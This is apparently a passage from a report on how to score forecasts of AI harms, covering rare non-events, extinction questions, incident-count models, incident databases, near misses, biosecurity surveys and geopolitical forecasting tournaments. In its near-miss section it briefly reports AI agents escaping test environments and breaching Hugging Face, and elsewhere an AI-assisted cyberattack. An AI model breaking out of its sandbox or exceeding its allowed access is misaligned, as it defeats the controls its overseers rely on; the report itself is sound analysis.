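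None of these methods helps much when both forecasters are wrong, since the winner may only be less wrong. They also need a realistic model of how the events depend on each other. If six of twenty events happen, the outcomes favour a forecaster who said 30% over one who said 10% by 22 to 1 if the events are independent, but by only 2.3 to 1 if both forecasters expected a correlation of 0.3. If none of the twenty happens, the outcomes favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by 6.7 to 1 under independence, but by only 1.7 to 1 with that correlation.

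## Scoring forecasts of incidents and catastrophes

A good record of forecasting AI benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone can forecast harm. Forecasting benchmark scores mainly requires judging how fast models will improve. Forecasting a billion-dollar cyberattack also requires judging who will use the models, how well defenders will cope, and whether anyone will trace the damage to AI. A person can judge model improvement well and the other factors badly, so it makes sense to score capability and harm forecasts separately.

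Forecasts of harm are also harder to score. Catastrophes are so rare that nearly every question about them resolves "no". Smaller incidents are common, but most are recorded by journalists and database editors, whose attention shifts from month to month.

### What a non-event is worth

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent disasters a 0.4% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.996/0.97, or 1.027, so a reader's odds should shift towards that forecast by less than 3%. Ten non-events shift them by about 30%. A single disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the higher forecast by 7.5, which cancels about 76 non-events.

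If the true probability is 3%, the evidence against the 0.4% forecaster grows by an average of about 0.035 log points per question, which is that forecaster's expected log loss from the earlier table. Reaching 20 to 1 requires 3.00 log points, the natural logarithm of 20, and so takes about 86 questions on average. If the true probability is 0.4%, the evidence in that forecaster's favor grows by an average of 0.0183 log points per question, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 164 questions.

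Chance can move the results far from these averages. If 3% is right, there is a 7% chance that none of the first 86 disasters happens, and the record would then favour the wrong forecaster by almost 10 to 1. For the evidence to favour the right forecaster by more than 20 to 1, at least three must happen, and the chance of that is slightly under half. Shared causes weaken the evidence further. If ten questions all depend on whether criminals get hold of one model, ten non-events may provide little more evidence than one.

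Non-events are much stronger evidence against high forecasts than against low ones, but they are weaker evidence when the risks are correlated. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks for the period from 2025 to 2030. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Suppose a sceptic gives each of the 18 a 1% chance and none of them happens. If the risks are independent, the outcome favours the sceptic over a forecaster who said 10% by 5.6 to 1. If a single cause determines whether all 18 happen or none do, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

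### Extinction forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true, and this breaks the proof that honest forecasts score best. If a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q and reports p, the only Brier penalty anyone will ever record is p², in the worlds where people survive. The expected recorded penalty is

(1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. The log score has the same flaw. In every ranking of extinction forecasts that a person can read, whoever said 0% is in first place.

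Under Bayes' rule, a year of survival favours a 0.4% forecast of extinction that year over a 3% forecast by a factor of 1.027. Even that small update is debatable, because no one could have observed extinction. Either way, scores on extinction questions can't show which forecasters understand the risk. Readers have to rely on forecasts of smaller disasters, which people would survive to score, and on arguments about how those disasters relate to extinction.

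### Counts and bursts

Lesser harms happen often enough for forecasters to predict how many there will be. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which applies when incidents occur independently and at a steady rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly y incidents is

e^(−μ) μ^y / y!

The variance equals μ, so a forecaster who expects 100 incidents is implicitly claiming a standard deviation of 10.

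The Poisson model fails when one campaign or software flaw produces many reports. Suppose a forecaster expects ten independent campaigns, each producing 20 reports. The expected total is 200, and under the Poisson model the total would have a standard deviation of about 14. But each campaign adds 20 reports at once, so the total's standard deviation is actually 20 × √10, or about 63.

Japan had a burst of this kind in 2026. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in each month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the September total as 303. A forecaster who expected September's rate to continue would have predicted about 162 reports in those 16 days,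 with a Poisson standard deviation of 13. The actual count was more than 50 standard deviations above that forecast.

Nippon.com reports that many of the attackers probably used AI tools, and that an attack on one cloud provider can affect several companies at once. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a sharp rise in breaches through outside suppliers such as email distribution platforms. Some of the 830 reports therefore probably share a cause, but the totals don't show how many, and attacks in general may also have become more common.

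The negative binomial distribution allows for bursts. It treats the rate itself as uncertain, as if nature first drew a rate and then generated a Poisson count from it. With mean μ, the variance is

μ + μ²/k,

where a smaller k means larger bursts. As k grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson.

An analyst can score a count forecast by applying the log score to the exact count or by using the ranked probability score, which *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes as an extension of the Brier score to counts. The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for "at most 0", "at most 1" and so on, like the CRPS for continuous quantities. The table compares two forecasts for the 16 days in October, both with a mean of 162.

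| | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 13 | 115 |
| Log score if the count is 162 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Log score if the count is 830 | −692 | −12.3 |
| Ranked probability score if the count is 162 (lower is better) | 3 | 27 |
| Ranked probability score if the count is 830 (lower is better) | 661 | 607 |

The negative binomial forecaster scores worse than the Poisson forecaster in an ordinary period and better in a burst. Under the log score, the Poisson forecaster would need about 300 ordinary periods to make up for one burst. Under the ranked probability score it would need two or three, so it would lead unless bursts came in at least about three periods out of ten. The log score is therefore the better choice for someone who cares about bursts. However, many forecasters submit a set of simulated counts instead of a formula, and the log score is infinitely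 bad if none of those counts equals the actual one.

Even the negative binomial with k = 2 gave only about a 0.04% chance of 830 or more reports. With k = 1, the chance would have been 0.6%. It is hard to choose a good value of k without having seen a burst, and a short record may not contain one.

A short test can also favour the wrong model. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) compared the Poisson and negative binomial distributions on retail sales, which occasionally spike. Under one scoring rule, averaging the models' ranks across products favoured the Poisson when the test period was short and the negative binomial when it was long. Averaging suitably scaled scores favoured the negative binomial regardless of the test period's length.

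*Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) uses a simulation to compare a Poisson model that had all the right predictors but did not allow for bursts with a negative binomial model that allowed for bursts but lacked one predictor. As the sample grew, the log score increasingly favoured the negative binomial model, whereas another scoring rule favoured the Poisson model more often. The choice of scoring rule can therefore determine whether a forecaster who understands the causes of incidents beats one who knows less about the causes but more about how unevenly incidents arrive.

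### What incident databases count

Japan's figures come from companies, which must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. Even so, the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. Most counts of AI incidents are not based on legally required reports.

The AI Incident Database collects "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use, mainly from news stories, and groups stories about the same event into one entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the next roundup (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 for the following three months. Judging by the entry numbers, there were 109 in the three months after that. The count for May to July 2026 was 148. A Poisson forecast based on the average of the previous three periods would have been four standard deviations too low.

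Much of that jump came from editorial work. Daniel Atherton, the editor who writes the roundups, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Some entries in the batch describe events from years earlier, so a question about "incidents in 2026" must specify whether it means events that happened that year or entries added that year.

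A forecasting question about incident counts has to specify the date on which the count will be read. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's totals keep changing, including those for past years. The same forecast for a given year could therefore be scored as correct in January but wrong in June.

Growing media attention can also raise incident counts. Globaia, which runs a website charting AI incidents, cites Stanford AI Index figures showing fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. It links the sharp rise in its own chart to the public release of language models. But Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that part of the increase reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. A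 forecaster who correctly predicts the rise may therefore have predicted an increase in media coverage as much as an increase in harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated monitor, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Language models read news summaries and sort events into incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event. A long-running scandal may therefore add several incidents to the count.

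The categories are also very broad. For one day in November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts as a hazard. OECD software also labelled as an incident a claim about layoffs that it described as "unverified and anonymous". According to the monitor's home page, incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news even as they seem to get more attention, so forecasts of the total and of the share could differ in direction.

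Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), which depended on these data, asked for the number involving healthcare from February to May 2026. The totals for the same months were 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Early on, the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a count between 105 and 134, and 2% to 165 or more. Growth at the same rate as the year before would have produced about 180. The crowd may have had good reason to expect a slowdown, but the 2024 and 2025 totals may not be comparable, because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024. It is applying the new method to older events, which could change the baseline after people have made their forecasts.

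Despite these faults, a contest can fairly use a database count if the question fixes the source, the snapshot date and the rule for late entries. The winner will be whoever best predicted that database's count. A narrower count of incidents that must be reported by law, such as Japan's, is better evidence of harm itself, although changes in the law or in how quickly companies notice breaches would still affect it.

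### Deciding how bad it was and whether AI caused it

A question about one serious incident avoids the problems of counting but depends on judgments of severity and cause. People disagree about severity even when they read the same reports. In a pilot study described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study is small, but a threshold such as "serious harm" in a forecasting question is likely to cause similar disagreements.

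Whether AI caused an incident is often harder to settle. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has fairly careful rules. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths would meet the threshold. Losses from several incidents can't be added together, and the harm must be something that would not have happened without an advanced AI system. Even so, one trader suggested that the event may already have happened, if a chatbot wrote the faulty code behind the CrowdStrike software failure. The market's creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted.

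The creator planned to cancel the question for any year that had only borderline cases. This avoids an arbitrary verdict, but it excludes years in which AI was only partly responsible for the harm, and such harm may be the most common kind. Another Manifold market, on 1,000 deaths blamed on AI, does add up deaths across a fleet of self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Because the rules differ, two people who agree about everything that will happen could still give these markets very different probabilities.

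Some questions leave the decision to one person. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* resolves however the Forbes columnist Rob Toews decides. That makes the outcome clear, but forecasters are then partly predicting Toews's judgment. A trader in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* complained that nothing would ever meet its "directly and unambiguously" standard, and that the result would show more about the resolver than about the incidents.

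Two Metaculus questions about serious incidents have resolved without much trouble, both "no". *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The crowd forecast, from 84 forecasters, was 0.5%. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) asked about an attack before 2025 in which language models played an important part, and the crowd forecast, from 132 forecasters, was 0.4%. Both forecasts were probably made when little time remained.

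The crowd was right to give low numbers, but the two results are almost no evidence of skill. They favour the crowd over someone who said 5% both times by only 1.1 to 1. Even that ratio assumes the questions were independent, although both were about AI and cyberattacks. The deadline also mattered, because Booth notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack that had used its Claude Code assistant.

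Metaculus forecasters have given an 80% chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance that one will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Forecasts this high will be easier to judge, because if the smaller disaster doesn't happen, the outcome will favour someone who said 10% over the crowd by 4.5 to 1.

### Near misses and lesser disasters

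Because catastrophes are so rare, forecasters could be scored instead on smaller events, on which they sometimes differ more. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chances of possible precursors to existential catastrophe. For the AI precursor, six members gave probabilities from 1% to 40%, and the group's combined figure was 9.7%. If the event doesn't happen, the outcome favours the member who said 1% over the one who said 40% by 1.65 to 1. It would take about 19 non-events to favour a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3% by as much.

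Near misses could be more informative still, but only if forecasters disagree about how often they occur. Suppose two forecasters agree that one near miss in 200 becomes a catastrophe. The first expects six near misses a year, which implies a 3% annual risk of catastrophe, and the second expects 0.8, which implies 0.4%. If five independent near misses happen in the first year, that result is about 130 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

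Suppose instead that they both expect six near misses a year but disagree about how many become catastrophes. The number of near misses, however large, then can't show which of them is right. Many disputes about AI risk are closer to this case. Both sides may expect AI agents to escape test environments from time to time, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but disagree about whether such an escape is the first step towards a disaster or a failure that people noticed and can fix.

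Near misses can also lower the risk by prompting repairs, so a year with many of them may be followed by a safer one. A company can avoid reporting a near miss more easily than a disaster. Five reports that trace back to one flaw are closer to one near miss than to five.

Near misses are most useful when forecasters record in advance how many they expect and what share will turn into something worse. Without that share, a reader can't use a good record on near misses to choose between two estimates of catastrophe risk.

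### Forecasting AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely humans were to accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answer would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

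| Experts' assumption | Median chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. The forecasts clearly underestimated AI capabilities, as the 2022 forecasts of AI benchmarks had.

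Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that someone who learns of the test result should raise their estimate of the epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. But the experts may have taken an early pass as a sign of much faster AI progress in general, or assumed that doing well on the test was closer to real laboratory skill than it is. The result therefore does not show that their 0.3% estimate was five times too low.

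In a later trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

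| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters expected too much of AI. The percentages correspond to five of 76 novices and four of 77, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the models. However, a 95% interval for the second group is about 1% to 13%, well below the overall median of 27%.

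The same broad community therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Someone who corrected for the first error by raising every AI forecast would have made the second worse. The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the trial's result, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from one noisy result.

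The trial lowered estimates of the larger risk only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median chance of an outbreak in 2028 causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Participants said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without.

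The starting figure of 0.3% is puzzling because AI had passed the virology test before this survey began, and experts in the earlier survey had said such a pass would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. Still, the gap suggests that people's conditional forecasts may not reliably predict what they will believe once the condition is met.

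The trial is a better stand-in for catastrophe than a database of near misses in that media attention could not affect its result. The researchers chose the tasks, counted every success and had a comparison group. The remaining disagreement is about how much novices' laboratory skill raises the risk of an epidemic. Outcomes will settle this slowly, because a 2028 without such an epidemic would favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only 1.012.

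## What geopolitical forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting skill is easier to study in geopolitics than in AI, because elections, wars and treaties provide hundreds of questions that resolve within months. If the skill superforecasters showed on such questions is general, a reader could use forecasters' geopolitical records to choose between them on AI risk, without waiting for AI questions to resolve.

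### Tetlock's political experts

Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed so deeply about the Cold War that Philip Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock published his answer in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had asked 284 people who analysed politics or economics for a living to give probabilities for events inside and outside their specialities. Most of the events would resolve within one, three or five years.

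Tetlock compared the specialists with people from other fields and with simple rules. One rule, base-rate extrapolation, assumes that each kind of event will keep happening as often as it has in the past. Looking back on the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that specialists struggled to outperform outsiders, and had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Both groups were less accurate about events further in the future.

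The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study beat random guessing, but they gained little from forecasting in their own field. Tetlock and colleagues therefore reject the popular reading, found on a Long Now Foundation page, that pundits are no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". The study also found that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory, so a poor average could hide some good forecasters.

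### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament that let researchers look for those good forecasters. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate daily probabilities on nearly 500 questions, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

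The project was also an experiment. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and tested three ways of improving accuracy:

- **Training.** A short course taught people to look for similar past events and to average several estimates.
- **Teams.** Some volunteers worked in groups that shared information and debated their reasons.
- **Tracking.** After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams and called them superforecasters.

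All three appeared to improve both calibration and discrimination. The training took less than an hour, yet trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over the four years. On an average score of 0.20, that is an improvement of 0.012 to 0.022, slightly more than a forecaster would gain by saying 70% instead of 60% for events that happen 70% of the time.

It would take hundreds of questions to distinguish two individuals that close in skill, but a randomised experiment can detect such a difference between groups with fewer. Averaging over many people removes most of the chance differences between the groups. Luck in the outcomes also largely cancels out, because the average forecasts of trained and untrained groups are usually close.

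The project then combined individual forecasts with algorithms that often pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two people start at 50%, see separate pieces of evidence and each move to 70%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. An average would stay at 70%, which is right only if both people saw the same evidence. The adjustment is therefore riskier when AI forecasters have all studied the same benchmark charts.

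### Did the best forecasters stay the best?

Luck helps forecasters reach the top 2%, so their scores the next year will usually be closer to the average (regression to the mean). If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected lead the next year is 2.4 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between people's scores in the two years. If the ranking were pure luck, both the correlation and the expected lead would be zero.

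Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions and many topics. In their book about the project, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the year-to-year correlation in forecasters' performance at about 0.65 and say that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year.

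The second figure is surprisingly high, because with a correlation of 0.65 and bell-shaped scores, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay there. The most likely explanation for much of the difference is that superforecasters had moved into elite teams with other excellent forecasters. Their continued success therefore reflects both the skill that got them selected and the help they received afterwards. Mellers and colleagues accept this, calling superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

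In three seasons, the project ran prediction markets alongside prediction polls, where people state probabilities directly. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports that markets and polls were equally good at identifying elite forecasters for polls. High earners in a market could be expected to keep outperforming after moving to an elite poll, so their success didn't depend entirely on the market format.

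The correlation of 0.65 can also be used to estimate roughly how well a record with fewer questions measures skill. In the shrinkage formula, it means that skill accounts for 65% of the variation in one year's scores and luck for the other 35%. The tournament had about 100 questions a year in its first two years. If those questions were independent, and skill varies as much among AI forecasters as it did among the volunteers, the formula gives the following figures for smaller records.

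| Independent questions | Expected correlation with next record | Expected later lead of the top 2%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The last row applies to forty AI questions with a few shared causes. The estimate is sensitive to correlation among the original tournament's questions. If those 100 questions gave only as much information as 50 independent ones, the correlation for ten questions would be 0.27 instead of 0.16. Either way, someone who finished in the top 2% on such a record would keep only a small part of their lead.

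### A million predictions, a few hundred outcomes

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, but those forecasts concerned only 199 events, so the number of forecasts can exaggerate the tournament's size. If someone revises a forecast fifty times, all fifty scores depend on the same outcome. The tournament therefore averaged each forecaster's daily scores on a question, so that frequent revisions did not give the question extra weight.

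Averaging scores over days doesn't correct for the correlation between separate questions that share a crisis. A forecaster who was right about the euro's survival would probably have done well on several questions about Greece, Spain and Italy. But the tournament covered many regions and subjects, so no single crisis could determine most of the results. If the 199 questions formed clusters of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the design effect would be 1.9, and the questions would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones. The 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk may be equivalent to only about ten.

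Question horizons of a few months also helped, because researchers could select people on one year's questions and test them on the next year's. A lucky guess about one crisis would help again only if the crisis continued in the same direction. The eurozone crisis may have helped some people in this way.

Because forecasters were assigned at random in the training and team experiments, a surprising outcome would affect trained and untrained forecasters alike and couldn't easily create a difference between them. Comparisons of superforecasters with AI specialists lack this protection, because the two groups began with different views about the shared cause of the outcomes.

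### Separating skill from easy questions

Participants in the tournament could choose which questions to answer and when. Someone who answers a question in its last week has more information than someone who answers it on the first day. Suppose the best available forecast is 70% at the start and 95% near the end. An accurate forecaster's expected Brier score then improves from 0.21 to 0.0475, although their skill hasn't changed.

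Item response models, which come from educational testing, try to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answered. In a common version, the probability that a person succeeds on a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. Take one person with θ = 1 and another with θ = 0. With a = 1, they have a 73% and a 50% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0. On a very easy question of difficulty −3, the chances are 98% and 95%. Success on the easy question therefore raises the estimate of someone's ability very little. The models can be extended to probability forecasts, and to other influences on a score, such as when the person answered.

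Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, applied this approach to the first two years of the tournament. After controlling for influences besides ability, they found that the evidence no longer supported the original conclusions that teams and training had improved forecasting ability. Random assignment doesn't fully rule out these other influences, because being in a team may change which questions people choose and how late they answer them.

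In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers describes the charge as "gaming" the tournament and proposes that the two sides work together to settle it. They disagree partly about what counts as skill. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* found that people who updated more often were more accurate. An intelligence agency that wants a good forecast every morning should value that habit, even if an item response model's estimate of ability excludes it. But the habit matters much less when choosing someone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, because readers need that estimate now, before most of the relevant news arrives.

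### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Few long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many historical ones were too imprecise to check. Tetlock collected a small set of scorable ones in 1988 and 1997, when he asked some of his participants about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022.

The forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change or a region secede. Nuclear status and borders both change slowly. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of these 47 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had studied it or written about it, and nine of the 34 forecasters in 1997 counted as experts on borders. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

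| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |
| Rise in Brier score per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

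Expertise clearly improved forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders. The proliferation experts both had fewer false alarms and missed fewer of the countries that went nuclear, so they were not simply giving higher probabilities to everything. They also beat a base-rate forecast, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rates from the actual outcomes, which nobody knew in advance.

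The evidence that proliferation experts forecast better than non-experts is weaker than its t statistic of 4.50 suggests. The statistic is based on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, but only ten of those ended in a "yes", all from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country overlap, and most countries appear in both 1988 and 1997. If the data behaved like 21 clusters of six with a correlation of 0.5, the t statistic would fall to 2.4. Even 2.4 may be too high, because Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 in response to India's tests, so the two countries' outcomes were not independent. The experts may have understood proliferation better, but the data contain little more than two independent events that could show it.

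As the forecasting horizon lengthened, Brier scores worsened 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation, but some worsening would occur even if forecasters knew as much about the distant future as about the near future. A longer period gives more events time to happen, which raises the base-rate variance. For proliferation, 2.4% of the questions resolved "yes" within five years and 12% within 25 years, so the variance rose from 0.023 to 0.105.

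The area under the curve (AUC), a measure of discrimination, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports AUCs of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on 25-year proliferation questions. Border questions were harder, with an AUC of 0.86 at five years and at least 0.75 at every horizon. The specialists' advantage on proliferation grew with the horizon.

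These results show that forecasts decades ahead can be useful. They are weaker evidence of how often such forecasts are useful, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects and describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Someone in 1997 could rule out most countries as future nuclear powers by looking at which had weapons programmes, but forecasters have no comparable list of candidates for the first AI catastrophe.

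### A million forecasts on four platforms

For a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts, mostly made by crowds, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts cover ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026).

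NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that the platforms' forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But the probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

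In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) objects to the attention given to calibration, because a market can be calibrated without containing any information. The objection is right about the study's headline result but less so about the whole study, which also measured accuracy. The study found that discrimination improved over time, which shows that the prices contained information.

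A million contracts provide far fewer than a million independent outcomes. One election can have a contract for every candidate, and one war can decide hundreds of contracts about ceasefires, territory and oil prices. If the outcomes of a thousand contracts on one war have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they provide less information than ten independent questions. The biases in particular subjects could therefore partly reflect how a few large events turned out. The overall calibration result is less vulnerable to this problem because it held across platforms and many subjects.

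An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract claims only that the forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty, and this weaker claim is well supported. But the study concerns crowds, so it gives little help in deciding which individual forecaster to trust.

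### Does the skill carry over to AI?

The best argument that skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to AI risk is that superforecasters' methods are not specific to politics. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* reports Tetlock's view that superforecasters stand out for their habits of mind, not inside knowledge. They think in probabilities, revise their beliefs when evidence arrives and commit to specific numbers. They were also accurate across the tournament's many topics, and nobody could have been a specialist in all of them.

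The tournament results are good evidence for AI questions that resemble the ones in the tournament, such as whether a legislature will pass an AI bill within six months or whether two governments will sign an agreement. These outcomes depend on institutions with a long history, so a forecaster can look up, for example, how often similar bills pass, then adjust for the details.

The same research suggests that superforecasters may do less well outside geopolitics. Political knowledge, reasoning ability and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy in the tournament, but political knowledge would help little in predicting a benchmark score. In the long-range study, proliferation experts beat well-educated generalists on a question about the spread of a dangerous technology. However, those generalists were not superforecasters, and experts on borders had no advantage over them, so the study doesn't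 show that AI experts would beat superforecasters on AI questions.

The accuracy of crowd forecasts has already failed to carry over to at least one technical subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets predicted infectious disease less accurately than simple baselines did. They note that market participants are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology. An epidemic resembles AI progress in that a quantity can multiply within months while past averages suggest little change.

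Forecasters may also learn a habit from geopolitical tournaments that makes them less accurate on AI questions. Governments usually survive the next six months and most threatened wars don't start, so a forecaster who leans towards the status quo will often score well. Suppose 10% of the changes asked about happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). If the same forecaster says 10% for AI advances and 60% of them happen, the average is 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

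The resolved AI questions from the 2022 tournament fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave the actual results lower probabilities than domain experts did. But those results largely share one cause, and the million-forecast study found the opposite error, with crowds expecting too much technological change. Both findings can be true if people overestimate the chance of a typical technological event but underestimate a few very fast trends. A general correction, upwards or downwards, would then improve forecasts on some AI questions and worsen them on others.

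We don't yet know how much forecasting skill declines on unfamiliar kinds of question, even for AI systems that now match top human forecasters on standard ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats measuring that decline as the field's next task, starting with conditional forecasts. Paleka and colleagues report little evidence that good results on current forecasting benchmarks reflect an ability that generalises. They add that forecasting platforms favour subjects that competitive forecasters find interesting, so even a long record may cover a narrow range of subjects.

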